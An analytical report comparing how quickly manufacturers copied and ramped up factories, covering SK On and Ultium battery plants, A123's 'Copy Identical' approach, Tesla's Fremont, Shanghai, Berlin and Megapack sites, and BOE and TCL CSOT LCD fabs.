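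The six-month norm is suspiciously short. SK On's Georgia plant had still not stabilized after more than six months, and the average plant in Fraunhofer's data does not pass 90 percent until its fifth year. SK On may have measured only the first few lines at Iváncsa, since 30 GWh is the plant's eventual capacity. It may also have made trial cells for months before it began counting. In late April 2024 KED Global still expected the plant to open in the second half of the year, but SK On later dated its commercial start to the second quarter. Even so, Iváncsa probably did ramp up faster than Komárom 2, which SK On was ramping up when it had far fewer experienced people to spare.

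Construction took 30 to 36 months at Iváncsa, compared with about two years at the first Komárom plant, although Iváncsa is designed to be four times the size. In 2021, SK planned to open the plant in the first quarter of 2024, and it opened only slightly late.

Georgia is a weaker test. The second plant started about nine months after the first and slightly ahead of the 2021 schedule. In November 2022 an analyst at Korea Investment & Securities predicted that experience and scale would help the second plant improve its yield faster, according to Oh's *Growing Earnings Expectations for SK On... Three Factors Holding It Back*. The prediction can't be checked against SK On's 2024 figure, which covers all its plants together.

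### Ultium's second plant

Ultium Cells, a joint venture between General Motors and LG Energy Solution, has two working plants. They should make a cleaner comparison than SK On's plants because they share owners, a customer and a country. The first, in Ohio, began production in August 2022, according to WFMJ's *Second Ultium plant ships first EV batteries*. The second is in Spring Hill, Tennessee, beside a GM car factory.

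Builders finished the steel frame at Spring Hill in June 2022 after six months' work, according to InsideEVs' *Ultium Cells Celebrates Completion Of Steel Building Structure in Tennessee*. Production was due in the last quarter of 2023, but the plant opened early in 2024. The frame therefore took about a quarter of the time between the first steel and the first shipments. The rest was spent completing the building, installing machines and getting them to work. The plant's initial capacity was 35 GWh a year, which LG planned to raise gradually to 50, according to Just Auto.

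In an April 2024 letter to shareholders, GM (2024) wrote that the Tennessee plant was "ramping even faster by applying lessons learned in Ohio". This is plausible, and GM could see the figures for both plants, but it published no yield or output for either, and the Tennessee plant had been open for less than four months. GM also reported in the letter that it had increased battery module production by 300 percent in six months. That is weak evidence about the new plant's cells, because module assembly is a separate operation.

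The American evidence is consistent with the evidence from Iváncsa but adds no figure. A second plant starts with the first plant's list of faults and some of its staff. It also gets any improvements the company has made since, and GM did not try to separate the effects of these factors.

### A123's "Copy Identical"

More than a decade earlier, the American company A123 Systems had tried something closer to Intel's rule. A123 grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but made its cells in Asia. Its Chinese factories made cylindrical cells, and Enerland, a South Korean company it had bought in 2007, made flat "prismatic" ones, according to Gereffi, Trigg and Lowe (2010), in *Case Study*. In 2009 the US Department of Energy awarded A123 $249 million to build plants in Michigan if the company matched the money.

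*Vertically Integrated Mass Production of Automotive Class Lithium Ion Batteries* (Alvarez, 2013) describes A123's plan to start with a "Copy Identical" approach at its first site, in Livonia, using the same processes and equipment as the Asian factories. Later sites would move to "Copy Improve", with nearly identical equipment but faster machines at the steps where a change carried little risk. This order makes sense if knowledge of a process is most fragile just after it moves. Even Livonia was not a perfect copy, because A123 added more automation for moving materials and controlling the process.

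The transfer was very fast at first. The project began in December 2009, and A123 Systems (2010) reported that cell production started in June 2010. It probably helped that Michigan had new factory buildings left unused by the slump in the car industry. The first line at Livonia qualified for production in December 2010 and the second in July 2011. Although both of these lines had qualified, A123 Systems said in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011, that its Michigan facilities were still not "operating at their yield and uptime targets". By the end of that year, Livonia had been making cells for about a year and a half.

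A more expensive problem emerged in March 2012, when battery packs failed in customers' vehicles. A123 found that an automatic welding machine at Livonia was miscalibrated. CBS News reported that this later caused a component to pierce the foil pouch around some cells, causing short circuits. A123 expected the replacements to cost about $55 million. Its chief executive, David Vieau, said the defect affected only some cells from Livonia and none of the hundreds of thousands of prismatic cells from its other plants, according to Green Car Reports' *A123 Systems to recall electric car battery packs for Fisker, others*.

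The other plants had made the same type of cell without the fault, so the design and the process were evidently sound. A123 had copied the machine but got one setting wrong, and the inspectors at Livonia could not see the resulting fault. Intel's engineers toured one another's fabs to find such differences, but a visit might not have caught a misaligned part hidden from view.

In February 2012, A123 decided to close its South Korean plant within months to save money and match capacity to demand. It planned to move some of the development and manufacturing engineers to other sites. The closure would still have removed the most obvious plant to compare Livonia with before Livonia had reached its targets. By May 2013, the next cell plant, which was meant to test "Copy Improve", was on hold until the market justified it.

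### Good yields and too few orders

Lack of demand has since become a bigger problem for the Korean makers as well. SK On lost 331.5 billion won (about $241 million) in the first quarter of 2024, while its officials were reporting yields above 90 percent. American customers were using up their stocks instead of ordering more cells. SK On's plants had an average operating rate of only 52.2 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Argus.

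Low yield and low utilisation both reduce a factory's sales. Utilisation is the share of a plant's capacity in use, and it can fall because machines break down or because nobody has ordered the cells. If SK On's operating rate counts the cells it starts, a 90 percent yield at 52 percent utilisation gives saleable output of 47 percent of capacity. At the old yield of 80 percent, output would have been 42 percent of capacity. Raising utilisation to 90 percent would give 72 percent, even at the old yield. SK On therefore had much more to gain in 2025 from finding new customers than from improving yield.

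SK On has been refitting its Georgia lines to find buyers. In 2024 it planned to convert lines at its second plant there from making cells for Ford to supplying Hyundai, which was selling far more electric cars in the United States. *SK On to ramp up output at its US battery plant* (Youd, 2025) reported that the company was changing some Georgia lines from nickel-based car cells to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry, for batteries that store power for the electricity grid. Production was due to start in the second half of 2026. The first large order was for 7.2 GWh over four years, an average of 1.8 GWh a year at a site that can make 22 GWh a year.

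In April 2026 SK On began moving production from its first Georgia plant to its second, and said it would convert part of the second to storage batteries, according to SMM's *SK On Consolidates Georgia Operations into Single Production System* (2026). Ultium's Tennessee plant is also due to make lithium iron phosphate cells, GM's president wrote in *From Tennessee to Michigan, GM is building a battery-powered future* (Reuss, 2025).

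New plants are still opening. Kothari reports in *Hyundai's $5 Billion EV Battery Plant In Georgia Powers Up* that Hyundai and SK On's factory in Bartow County, Georgia, started trials in June 2026 and reached early production by mid-July, about a year later than planned. The factory is designed to make 35 GWh of batteries a year, but electric car sales have slowed since the federal tax credit ended, and it is unclear when the factory will reach full capacity. An immigration raid in 2025 delayed another Georgia battery plant, which Hyundai owns with LG.

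A slow climb in output at Bartow County will therefore be poor evidence of how well SK On copied its process. Weak demand may well affect yield too, both for better and for worse. Engineers under less pressure to ship cells have more time to adjust the machines, but they have half as many cells to learn from when a line runs at half capacity. Converting a line to another chemistry also makes some of what they have learned useless.

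## Tesla's factories from Nevada to Shanghai and Berlin

SK On used newer equipment and more automation at Iváncsa, so its faster ramp there doesn't show how much a manufacturer gains by keeping a working design unchanged. The American carmaker Tesla is a better test. Since 2017 it has repeated lines for assembling cars, battery packs and grid batteries, and it has also tried to introduce heavily automated production, a new battery cell and car bodies made from very large castings.

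Tesla also reports weekly output for some of its factories, which is a better measure of a working factory than the date of its first car. According to Electrek (2023), the company generally counts 5,000 cars a week, or about 250,000 a year, as volume production.

### The Model 3 and too much automation

Tesla began building its first battery factory, in Nevada, in 2014. The Japanese company Panasonic makes cells there, and Tesla assembles them into modules and packs for the cars it builds in Fremont, California. Tesla began producing the Model 3, a cheaper car than its earlier ones, in the third quarter of 2017 and delivered only 222 that quarter.

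In a letter to shareholders that autumn, Tesla (2017) blamed the Nevada line that packages cells into modules. Outside suppliers had made key elements of the first two of the line's four zones, and Tesla had to take over both zones and redesign much of them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, later said that two of the four zones "flat out didn't work", in Axios' *Musk* (2018). He admitted on the *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call* that the company had probably been a little overconfident, because modules were what it should have been best at.

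Other parts of the process were further along. In short bursts, the paint shop and the lines for stamping, seats and drive units could each handle more than 1,000 cars a week, while body welding, pack assembly and final assembly managed about 500. But a car has to pass through every stage, so if r₁, r₂ and so on are the weekly rates of the n stages,

weekly output = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

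Speeding up any stage except the slowest doesn't raise output. When engineers speed up the slowest stage, output jumps to the limit of the next slowest. Tesla called this growth a "stepped exponential" and warned that it made dates hard to predict. In late 2017 it expected to make 5,000 cars a week by late March 2018. By February, Tesla (2018) was aiming for 2,500 a week by the end of March and 5,000 by the end of June.

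Output reached 2,270 a week in April. By then Tesla had installed several semi-automated module lines instead of waiting for a fully automated one that its engineers were building in Germany. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had made a mistake by "adding too much automation too quickly". It had gone back to manual or semi-automated work in two steps of final assembly and in part of the factory's system for moving materials. It still considered automation a success in most of the process, including welding.

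The next obstacle was the main final-assembly line at Fremont, where hundreds of robotic lifters brought parts to the cars and broke down too often. Even reliable machines can stop a line often if there are enough of them. If a line has 300 lifters, each is down for one minute in a thousand, and any failure stops the line, then the line can run only 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

After new machinery delayed the Model 3 launch, Tesla built another assembly line with a layout and processes like those it already used for its older cars. Tesla (2018) reported that the simpler line matched the automated one in quality and roughly in cost. The added line helped Tesla make 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018, nine to twelve months after production began.

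Cell production in Nevada grew much more smoothly. By the end of July 2018 the factory was making batteries at a rate of about 20 GWh a year, which Tesla said made it the largest battery plant in the world. Panasonic was an experienced cell maker, while Tesla's module line was new, and Tesla named that line in these letters as the main constraint on the Model 3. But Tesla implied in a later letter that a cell shortage had held back its grid and home batteries.

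The Model Y, the next car built at Fremont, is a closer test of how much repetition helps. Tesla designed it to share about 75 percent of its components with the Model 3. Production began in January 2020 and had reached the line's installed capacity by the end of June, according to Tesla's *Q2 2020 Update* (2020). The line had run for only about four months of that time because of pandemic closures. The Model 3 had taken more than nine months to reach the same weekly rate. Tesla didn't state the rate, but the Model 3's output nine months into its ramp suggests it was a little over 2,000 cars a week.

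The Model Y ramped up in less than half the time the Model 3 took. Its mostly unchanged design probably explains much of the difference, but the Fremont workers had also had two and a half years of practice, and the Model Y shared some of its production capacity with the Model 3.

### Shanghai

Tesla agreed to build a car factory in Shanghai in July 2018 and told shareholders to expect the first cars in about three years. It was making trial cars there about 15 months after the agreement.

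Construction started on 7 January 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. Tesla began moving machinery in during the second quarter. Counts of the build time range from eight months to twelve, depending on where they stop:

- Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, count eight months to trial cars.
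- Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* gives 168 working days from permits to a finished plant, which is also about eight months.
- Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019), which announced the trial cars in October, counts 10 months until the plant was ready for production.
- The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) counts twelve months to official operation in January 2020.

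All of these times are much shorter than CATL's in Germany or Hungary, but CATL was building cell plants, which are more demanding. The Shanghai plant stamps, welds, paints and assembles cars.

Tesla made the same car in Shanghai as in Fremont but simplified the factory. Tesla (2019) attributed the short schedule to a "radical simplification" of the layout and processes used in Fremont. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) includes plans of both factories, which show two final-assembly areas at Fremont and one in Shanghai. In early 2020 the Shanghai factory made only one version of the Model 3, according to Tesla's *Q1 2020 Update* (2020). Tesla had planned to keep shipping the more expensive versions from the United States.

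This was looser than Intel's Copy Exactly, which would have kept the old layout. But the changes seem mostly to have removed complications, which is safer than adding new machinery. They also saved money, and Tesla put the capital cost per unit of capacity about 65 percent below that of its American Model 3 lines. Cheaper construction in China presumably explains some of the saving, but probably not most, since Tesla expected to save about 50 percent when it used lessons from Shanghai to add the Model Y at Fremont.

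The production ramp is harder to judge. In early January 2020, Tesla (2020) said the factory had made just under 1,000 saleable cars and had demonstrated a rate of more than 3,000 a week, excluding local battery pack production. That rate matched the factory's installed capacity of 150,000 cars a year, but reaching it briefly is much easier than sustaining it. The factory then closed on 29 January because of the coronavirus, according to the Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020).

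In April Tesla expected to build about 4,000 cars a week by the middle of the year. By October the Model 3 line had reached its designed rate, and Tesla had raised its capacity to 250,000 cars a year. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2020 Update* (2021) confirmed a rate of more than 5,000 a week. Tesla probably reached that rate in the second half of 2020, 18 to 24 months after construction began.

### Suppliers and officials in Shanghai

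Tesla started production in Shanghai before it had a complete local supply chain. It began making battery packs there only in late December 2019, so most of the first thousand cars must have used packs from elsewhere. Zheng, writing in the Chinese trade press in spring 2020, put the local share of the factory's supply chain at less than 50 percent. Imported parts let the factory start early, much as imported cells did for CATL in Thuringia. Local suppliers mattered more for cost. In October 2020, Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2020) credited cheaper batteries and more local purchasing for a cut in the Model 3's price to 249,900 yuan.

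The Chinese authorities helped Tesla a great deal. China had previously made foreign carmakers either form a joint venture with a local company or pay a 25 percent import tax, and Tesla was the first to own a car factory there outright. Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai* records that the public consultation on the first phase's environmental impact opened on 24 October 2018 and was due to last ten working days. The city then issued a permit for work to begin after 29 December, less than six months after the July agreement. Chinese banks lent Tesla $1.4 billion.

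Tesla also needed national approval to make cars, which came on 17 October 2019, according to TechNode (2019), just as trial production was starting. Tesla still had to finalise its licence before it could increase production, but the paperwork and the factory were ready at nearly the same time. Fast permits kept the finished factory from standing idle, though they can't explain how the builders finished it in under a year.

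### Berlin

Tesla announced a factory near Berlin in November 2019 and began construction in May 2020. It built under roughly 20 preliminary permits, with no guarantee of a final one, according to DW's *Elon Musk hosts Tesla Gigafactory opening*. Clean Energy Wire reported that Tesla had planned to open the factory in July 2021, but construction delays and missing official clearance pushed the date back.

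The main environmental dispute was about water. DW mentions concern about treating wastewater from the battery factory planned for the site, and Bloomberg's *Tesla’s German Bureaucracy Breakthrough Dimmed by Supply Risks* (2022) mentions how much water the project would use. In late 2021 the state of Brandenburg let Tesla expand test-car production, but the company could not sell those cars. The final permit came on 4 March 2022, with conditions on water use and air pollution. Tesla handed over the first cars on 22 March, about 22 months after construction began.

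If the line could have made cars for sale in late 2021, the wait for the permit delayed the factory by three to five months, less than half of the roughly one-year gap between Berlin and Shanghai. Even without the wait, the factory would have taken 17 to 19 months to build, nearly twice as long as Shanghai. Building under a series of preliminary permits may also have slowed the work, so the total delay caused by the authorities could be longer.

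The ramp took another year. InsideEVs' *Tesla Giga Berlin Production Rate Increased To 5,000 Model Y Per Week* (2023) lists the dates of each milestone:

| Cars in a week | Date reached | Time since first deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 June 2022 | 3 months |
| 2,000 | 1 October 2022 | 6 months |
| 3,000 | 18 December 2022 | 9 months |
| 4,000 | 27 February 2023 | 11 months |
| 5,000 | 25 March 2023 | 12 months |

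Tesla had aimed for 5,000 by the end of 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned a halt in July 2022 to modify workstations, and Electrek noted that parts were scarce worldwide.

Tesla's three launches look surprisingly similar once the first cars appear:

| Line | Construction began | First cars | 5,000 a week | Time from first cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3, Fremont | Existing car factory | Third quarter of 2017 | End of June 2018 | 9 to 12 months |
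| Model 3, Shanghai | 7 January 2019 | Trial cars by October 2019 | Second half of 2020 | About 9 to 15 months |
| Model Y, Berlin | May 2020 | First deliveries on 22 March 2022 | 25 March 2023 | 12 months |

The two copies took about as long to reach 5,000 cars a week as the original had, even though they were building a proven car and the original began with machines that didn't work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shanghai, which lost time to the pandemic and started with capacity for only 3,000 a week. Berlin also faced a parts shortage.

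Experienced workers also seem to have mattered. At Fremont, workers who had been making the Model 3 for years raised Model Y output to a little over 2,000 a week in about four months of operation. Berlin's new workforce took more than six months to pass 2,000 a week, even though the Model Y was an established product by then. Design changes may explain part of the difference, because Tesla said in 2020 that it was making further structural improvements for Berlin based on lessons from its earlier factories.

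### A cell with no line to copy

The battery factory that complicated Berlin's permit was meant to make a new type of cell. Tesla Oracle's *First Giga Berlin-made Tesla Model Y deliveries are expected to happen* (2022) cites the state's environment ministry, which said approval took longer because Tesla had added a building for these cells to its application. Tesla Oracle is a fan site, so this is weak evidence, but it fits DW's report about the wastewater. The plan to make the new cell had probably delayed a car factory that depended less on new technology.

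Tesla had presented the cell in September 2020. It is a cylinder 46 millimetres across and 80 millimetres high, which is why it is called the 4680. Large cylinders overheat easily during fast charging, so Tesla changed how the electrodes connect to the rest of the cell. It also planned to replace the usual wet coating of electrodes with a process that presses dry powder into a film.

With a dry process, a factory could do without the ovens and the tuning that makes wet coating so risky during a ramp. But Tesla would have to discover how the new process failed, because no older factory could supply tested settings, a list of known faults or workers who had run the line before.

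Tesla projected that one assembly line could make 20 GWh of cells a year, about as much as the whole Nevada factory was making in July 2018. It expected capital spending per gigawatt-hour to fall by 69 percent, with about half of the reduction coming from changes to the cell factory. It also planned to build the cells directly into the car's body, between giant castings, so that the pack would help hold the car together.

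All these figures were projections, and Tesla published them without a yield for the new process. The plan changed the cell, how its electrodes were made, the line speed and the car's structure at the same time. A fault in any of them could delay the others, as the module line had delayed the Model 3 in 2017.

### The Megapack plants

Tesla has come closest to plain copying with the Megapack, a container-sized battery for electricity grids. It first made the Megapack in Nevada, then in a dedicated plant at Lathrop, California. According to Teslarati, Tesla had nearly completed a Shanghai plant with a planned capacity of 10,000 units a year while Lathrop, after a couple of years of increasing production, was still working towards the same goal.

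Construction of Tesla's Shanghai Megapack plant began in May 2024, and the Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles* says the plant made its first product nine months later. Its annual capacity is 10,000 units, or about 40 GWh. The plant cost $200 million, or $5 million per gigawatt-hour of annual capacity, while CATL's plan for Debrecen comes to €73 million per gigawatt-hour, roughly fifteen times as much. The main reason for the difference is that a Megapack plant assembles batteries from finished cells, and the most expensive and difficult steps take place in another company's factory. The nine months to first product are therefore a poor guide to how fast anyone could copy a complete battery supply chain.

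Shanghai's ramp-up is less clear. In 2026, Energy-Storage.news put the annual output of the plants in Lathrop, California, and Shanghai at around 40 GWh, which could mean each plant or both together. If each plant made that much, Shanghai reached its full rate within about 18 months of opening, probably faster than Lathrop. If 40 GWh is the combined total, the two plants together were running at half their planned capacity. The figure could also refer to capacity rather than production.

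A third plant, at Brookshire near Houston, Texas, has just started production. SMM's *Tesla Starts Megapack 3 Production in Texas* (2026) reported the first unit on 6 August 2026. The plant took 16 months from groundbreaking to production, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Megapack 3 production with 28% more energy per unit*. That was seven months longer than Shanghai took, even though Tesla had leased two buildings in a business park for the Texas plant.

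The product could account for some of the delay. Brookshire makes the Megapack 3, which has new cells, larger modules and a much simpler cooling system. Tesla also replaced 24 cable connections with three solid metal links, Asianet Newsable reported. These changes should eventually make each unit easier to build, but they prevent Brookshire from simply reusing Lathrop's settings and work instructions. Because Tesla changed both the country and the product, their effects are hard to separate. The plant still started slightly ahead of its schedule, which called for production in late 2026.

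Brookshire has a design capacity of 50 GWh a year. At 5 MWh per unit, that is still 10,000 units, so the extra capacity comes from putting more energy into each unit. Tesla plans to supply some of the cells from a new factory in Nevada with a capacity of 7 GWh a year, enough for 14 percent of Brookshire's planned output.

Deliveries should begin towards the end of 2026, but the plant will probably take much longer to reach full output. According to Teslarati, a tax agreement with the county requires 375 jobs in 2026, 750 in 2027 and 1,500 in 2028. If Tesla hires no faster than that, the plant will have a quarter of its planned workforce in its first year.

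## Building large LCD fabs in China, Japan and South Korea

Makers of liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels have changed less between plants than Tesla, which usually changed the country, the product or both. The Chinese companies BOE and TCL CSOT each built two fabs for the industry's largest glass sheets. Each company's second fab was also in China, made the same kind of television panel as the first and broke ground roughly two years later.

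### How a panel is made

An LCD panel is two sheets of glass with a film of liquid crystal a few thousandths of a millimetre thick between them. A lamp behind the panel shines through it, and a voltage across the liquid crystal controls how much light gets out at each point. A 4K television has about 8.3 million pixels, each with red, green and blue parts, so it needs almost 25 million transistors to set the voltages.

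The fab makes these transistors on one of the sheets, called the array. Machines deposit a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon over the whole sheet, coat it with a light-sensitive resist and shine light through a patterned mask. They wash away part of the resist, etch the film where it is bare and strip off the remaining resist. An ordinary television panel needs about four or five of these rounds, whereas an advanced chip needs dozens. The panel's lines are a few microns wide, far coarser than those on a modern chip.

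The other sheet is the colour filter, a black grid filled with red, green and blue dots. Machines treat the inner surfaces of both sheets so that the crystals will line up, put drops of liquid crystal on one sheet and a bead of sealant around each panel, and press the sheets together in a vacuum. Cutters then divide the joined sheets into panels. In the final stage, module assembly, workers and machines add polarising films, driver chips and the backlight, often in a separate plant.

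### Why the glass grew

A display generation (Gen) is a size class of glass. Gen 8.5 sheets measure 2,200 by 2,500 millimetres, and Gen 10.5 sheets measure 2,940 by 3,370, according to Applied Materials (2016), an American maker of production equipment. A 65-inch panel is about 1,439 millimetres wide and 809 high. Ignoring the narrow margins between panels, the layouts are:

Gen 8.5: three panels along the long side (2,427 mm) × one along the short side (1,439 mm) = 3 panels

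Gen 10.5: four panels along the long side (3,236 mm) × two along the short side (2,878 mm) = 8 panels

The larger sheet has 1.8 times the area of a Gen 8.5 sheet but holds 2.7 times as many 65-inch panels. The panels cover 94 percent of the larger sheet, compared with 63 percent of the Gen 8.5 sheet. A Gen 8.5 fab can cut smaller panels from the leftover strip, but it then has to find buyers for them. Information Display's *Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market* gives the same count of eight 65-inch panels per large sheet, or six 75-inch ones.

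Japan's Sharp had moved up earlier, to a Gen 10 sheet of 2,880 by 3,130 millimetres. The sheet was about 11 centimetres too short for the eight-panel layout, so Sharp could cut at most six 65-inch panels from it. A fab's machines fit only one size of glass, so the mistake was hard to correct later.

### How long the fabs took

Sharp started building its fab at Sakai, near Osaka, in November 2007 and opened it on 1 October 2009, according to Sharp's *Operations Begin at World's First LCD Panel Plant Employing 10th-Generation Glass Substrates* (2009). CDRinfo's *Sharp Invests in New 10G LCD Plant* (2007) reported that Sharp originally aimed to open it in March 2010. Sharp planned to start with capacity for 36,000 sheets a month and later double it.

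BOE's first Gen 10.5 fab, B9 in Hefei, also started production early. BOE broke ground on 2 December 2015 and planned to start production in the second quarter of 2018, according to *BOE unveils Hefei plant for massive LCD panels* (Chu, 2015). It announced the start on 20 December 2017 (BOE, 2017). The market research firm TrendForce (2015) reported a capacity of 90,000 sheets a month at the groundbreaking, but by the time production started the design capacity had risen to 120,000.

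The production start dates in the table are those given by each fab's owner, except for TCL CSOT's second fab, t7, where the date is the planned start reported in May 2020.

| Fab | Construction began | Production began | Time between | Cost | Sheets a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, Sakai (Gen 10) | November 2007 | 1 October 2009 | 22 to 23 months | ¥380 billion | 72,000 |
| BOE B9, Hefei | 2 December 2015 | 20 December 2017 | 24 to 25 months | 45.8 billion yuan | 120,000 |
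| TCL CSOT t6, Shenzhen | By March 2017 | 14 November 2018 | At least 19 months | 46.5 billion yuan | 90,000 |
| Sakai Display Products, Guangzhou | 1 March 2017 | 31 July 2019 | 29 months | 61 billion yuan, including glassmaking | 90,000 |
| BOE B17, Wuhan | January 2018 | December 2019 | 22 to 24 months | 46 billion yuan | 120,000 |
| TCL CSOT t7, Shenzhen | 11 November 2018 | End of 2020 (planned) | About 25 months | 42.7 billion yuan | 90,000 |

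The cost of B9 comes from Caixin Global's *BOE Makes Big Bet on Big Screens* (2017). TCL gave the opening date and cost of t6, and Kuo and Shen's *The rise of 10.5/11G lines and new forces* reported in March 2017 that construction of t6 had already started. The groundbreaking date for the Guangzhou fab comes from Qiu's *Foxconn to build world-giant plant* (2017), and the opening date comes from Yicai Global. Sakai Display Products, an affiliate of the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn, owned the Guangzhou fab and also ran Sharp's Sakai fab.

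Most of these fabs took about two years to start production, no quicker than the average chip fab in VerWey's sample. So a simpler process did not make them much faster to build.

### Whether the second fab was faster

BOE gave unusually detailed dates for its B17 fab in *关于京东方科技集团股份有限公司非公开发行A股股票发审委会议准备工作告知函的回复* (2021), a reply to questions from China's securities regulator. Builders finished the main structure in November 2018, ten months after starting. Machines began to arrive in May 2019, the first panel lit up in September, and volume production started in December.

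It is harder to tell which of these stages B9 had reached when it opened. ETNews described the event in December 2017 as a lighting ceremony, at which BOE showed customers samples of a 75-inch panel, and Caixin expected screens to reach the market only in early 2018. That sounds more like B17's first panel than its volume production. If so, B17 took about 20 months to reach this stage, compared with 24 for B9. If B9 was already producing in volume, copying it saved two months or less. BOE spent almost exactly the same amount on each fab, so copying did not make the second one noticeably cheaper.

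TCL CSOT's second fab, t7, cost 8 percent less than its first for the same capacity, but there is no sign that it was built faster. The builders closed t7's roof in under five months, nearly a month ahead of schedule, according to Shenzhen Daily's *TCL's new production line to go into use* (2020). B17's structure had taken twice as long, yet B17 needed less time overall than TCL CSOT planned for t7. In 2026 TCL CSOT claimed an industry record for finishing the main structure of another display fab in 151 days, about as long as t7's roof had taken seven years earlier. Chinese builders seem to have got close to the limit for this stage by 2019, and most of a project's time is spent on later stages.

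Sakai Display Products' second large fab, in Guangzhou, took about six months longer than the one in Sakai. The company was working in another country, with larger glass, on a project that included a glass plant. It had also planned a slower schedule from the start. Eye on Taiwan's *Hon Hai breaking new ground* reported at the groundbreaking that production would begin in 2019, and it did.

So in the best case a second fab saved about four months. One reason it didn't save more is that B9 was itself partly a copy. BOE had already built Gen 8.5 fabs in several Chinese cities, and the one in Beijing reached its full capacity of 90,000 sheets a month, with a 94 percent yield, in July 2012, according to Marbridge Daily's *BOE's 8.5G Panel Line Reaches Full Capacity* (2012). BOE and TCL CSOT also started their second fabs too early to learn much from the first. BOE began building B17 only weeks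 after it opened B9, and TCL CSOT broke ground on t7 three days before it celebrated the start of production at t6.

Experience may have helped more with yield. B17 reached its target yield in March 2020, six months after its first panel, while Wuhan was under coronavirus lockdown. By April 2021 the yield was above 95 percent. If fatal defects occur at random and each sheet holds eight panels, that means an average of at most about 0.4 fatal defects per ten-square-metre sheet (8 × −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.41). Battery plants take years to pass 90 percent, according to Fraunhofer's figures.

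Volume rose more slowly than yield. BOE said B17 was running at its full 120,000 sheets a month by April 2021, at most 19 months after the first panel. The process was already working well a year earlier, so the pandemic, weak demand or late machines probably held output back more than technical problems did.

### Tools, glass and people

BOE got much of its experience from the companies that sold it machines. For B9, it ordered film-deposition equipment from Applied Materials, which had supplied it before. BOE's president, Xiaodong Liu, told Applied Materials that BOE had chosen it because of their past successes together, and that a fast ramp and high yield were priorities. The machines still had to be larger than any BOE had used.

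The same was true of exposure tools, which project the mask's pattern onto the glass. Kuo and Shen counted seven companies that wanted to build fabs for Gen 10.5 or larger glass in early 2017, and all of them would have needed these tools at about the same time. A queue for tools could explain part of the six months between the completion of B17's structure and the arrival of its first machines. But fitting out a clean room also takes months, and the published dates do not show how much of the gap was due to each.

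At full capacity, B9 needs about 8,000 sheets of glass a day, half for the transistor arrays and half for the colour filters. Each sheet is about three metres square and roughly half a millimetre thick, which makes it awkward to transport. The American glassmaker Corning announced a plant in Hefei in the same month that BOE broke ground there. Sharp had earlier put its suppliers on the site of its Sakai fab, and *Sharp Plans New LCD Plant* (2007) mentions that Corning intended to build there too. A company that copies one of these fabs therefore needs a copy of the glass plant as well, though the two can be built at the same time.

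BOE at first had to train people abroad, so it recruited students of subjects such as microelectronics and chemistry and sent them overseas, according to Euromoney's *Domestic companies*. By the time it built B17, it could draw on its own fabs for staff, and it supplied all of the new plant's senior managers.

### Public money

Chinese cities and provinces paid for much of this expansion. For a 46 billion yuan fab in Wuhan, the city and a fund based in Hubei province agreed to put in up to 20 billion yuan, and BOE 6 billion, according to Caixin Global (2017). Loans covered most of the rest. BOE contributed 13 percent of the cost but controlled the fab, because the city's investment company had promised to vote as BOE wished.

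Once the fab was working, BOE planned to buy 24 percent of it from the city and the fund for 6.5 billion yuan. Based on figures in BOE's *2021年非公开发行A股股票预案（修订稿）* (2021), a plan for a share issue, that was about 4 percent more than the sellers had paid in. They had carried much of the risk of construction and the ramp-up of production for a very small return. Fuzhou, where BOE had built a Gen 8.5 fab, was even more generous. A city-owned company lent BOE 10.9 billion yuan without interest and later forgave 6.3 billion of it.

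Shenzhen's industrial development fund invested in t7 alongside TCL. In 2025 TCL bought the fund's 21.5 percent stake in a Shenzhen display subsidiary that appears to own both large fabs, according to FilingReader's *TCL Tech completes asset transfer in acquisition deal* (2025), an automated summary of a company filing.

This money probably increased the number of fabs more than it sped up any one of them. Builders worked on B17, t6 and the Guangzhou fab at the same time for most of 2018. BOE could hardly have paid for B17 on its own while B9 was still ramping up.

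BOE also left floor space at B17 for another 25,000 sheets a month, and in March 2021 it decided to spend 3.8 billion yuan filling that space, according to SMM's *BOE plans to expand the TFT-LCD production line by 3.775 billion yuan* (2021). Per sheet of monthly capacity, the extension cost about 40 percent as much as the original fab.

### Lines bought whole

A company can also expand by buying a fab from a firm that wants to leave the business. At the end of 2020, BOE paid 5.6 billion yuan for 81 percent of a Gen 8.5 fab in Nanjing, which had lost 1.4 billion yuan that year. The fab's losses slowed to 144 million yuan in its first quarter under BOE.

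BOE can't take much credit for this, because panel prices were rising. The Nanjing fab's revenue was 15 percent above its 2020 quarterly average, while revenue at the Gen 8.5 fabs BOE had built itself was 33 percent above that average in Fuzhou and 36 percent above it in Hefei. One quarter is too short to judge a takeover, but the fab BOE bought was clearly lagging behind the ones it had built.

South Korean companies have mostly been selling or closing LCD plants. Samsung had shut a factory with 3 percent of the LCD market before work began in Guangzhou, according to Prothom Alo's *Foxconn joint venture to build $8.8b LCD plant in China*. LG Display transferred its own LCD plant in Guangzhou to TCL CSOT in April 2025, Evertiq (2025) reported. TrendForce expected TCL CSOT to spend one to two years lowering the plant's production costs, according to I-Connect007.

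A company that buys a working fab gains capacity without waiting for one to be built. But the purchase adds nothing to the world's capacity, so counting these purchases overstates how fast the industry as a whole can copy its factories.

### Falling prices

Information Display estimated that the fabs of this size under discussion in 2017 would increase the world's capacity for large panels by as much as 60 percent. Panel prices fell through 2018 and 2019 as new fabs opened. B9 lost 2.5 billion yuan in 2019, barely broke even in 2020 and then made 739 million yuan in the first quarter of 2021, after prices had recovered.

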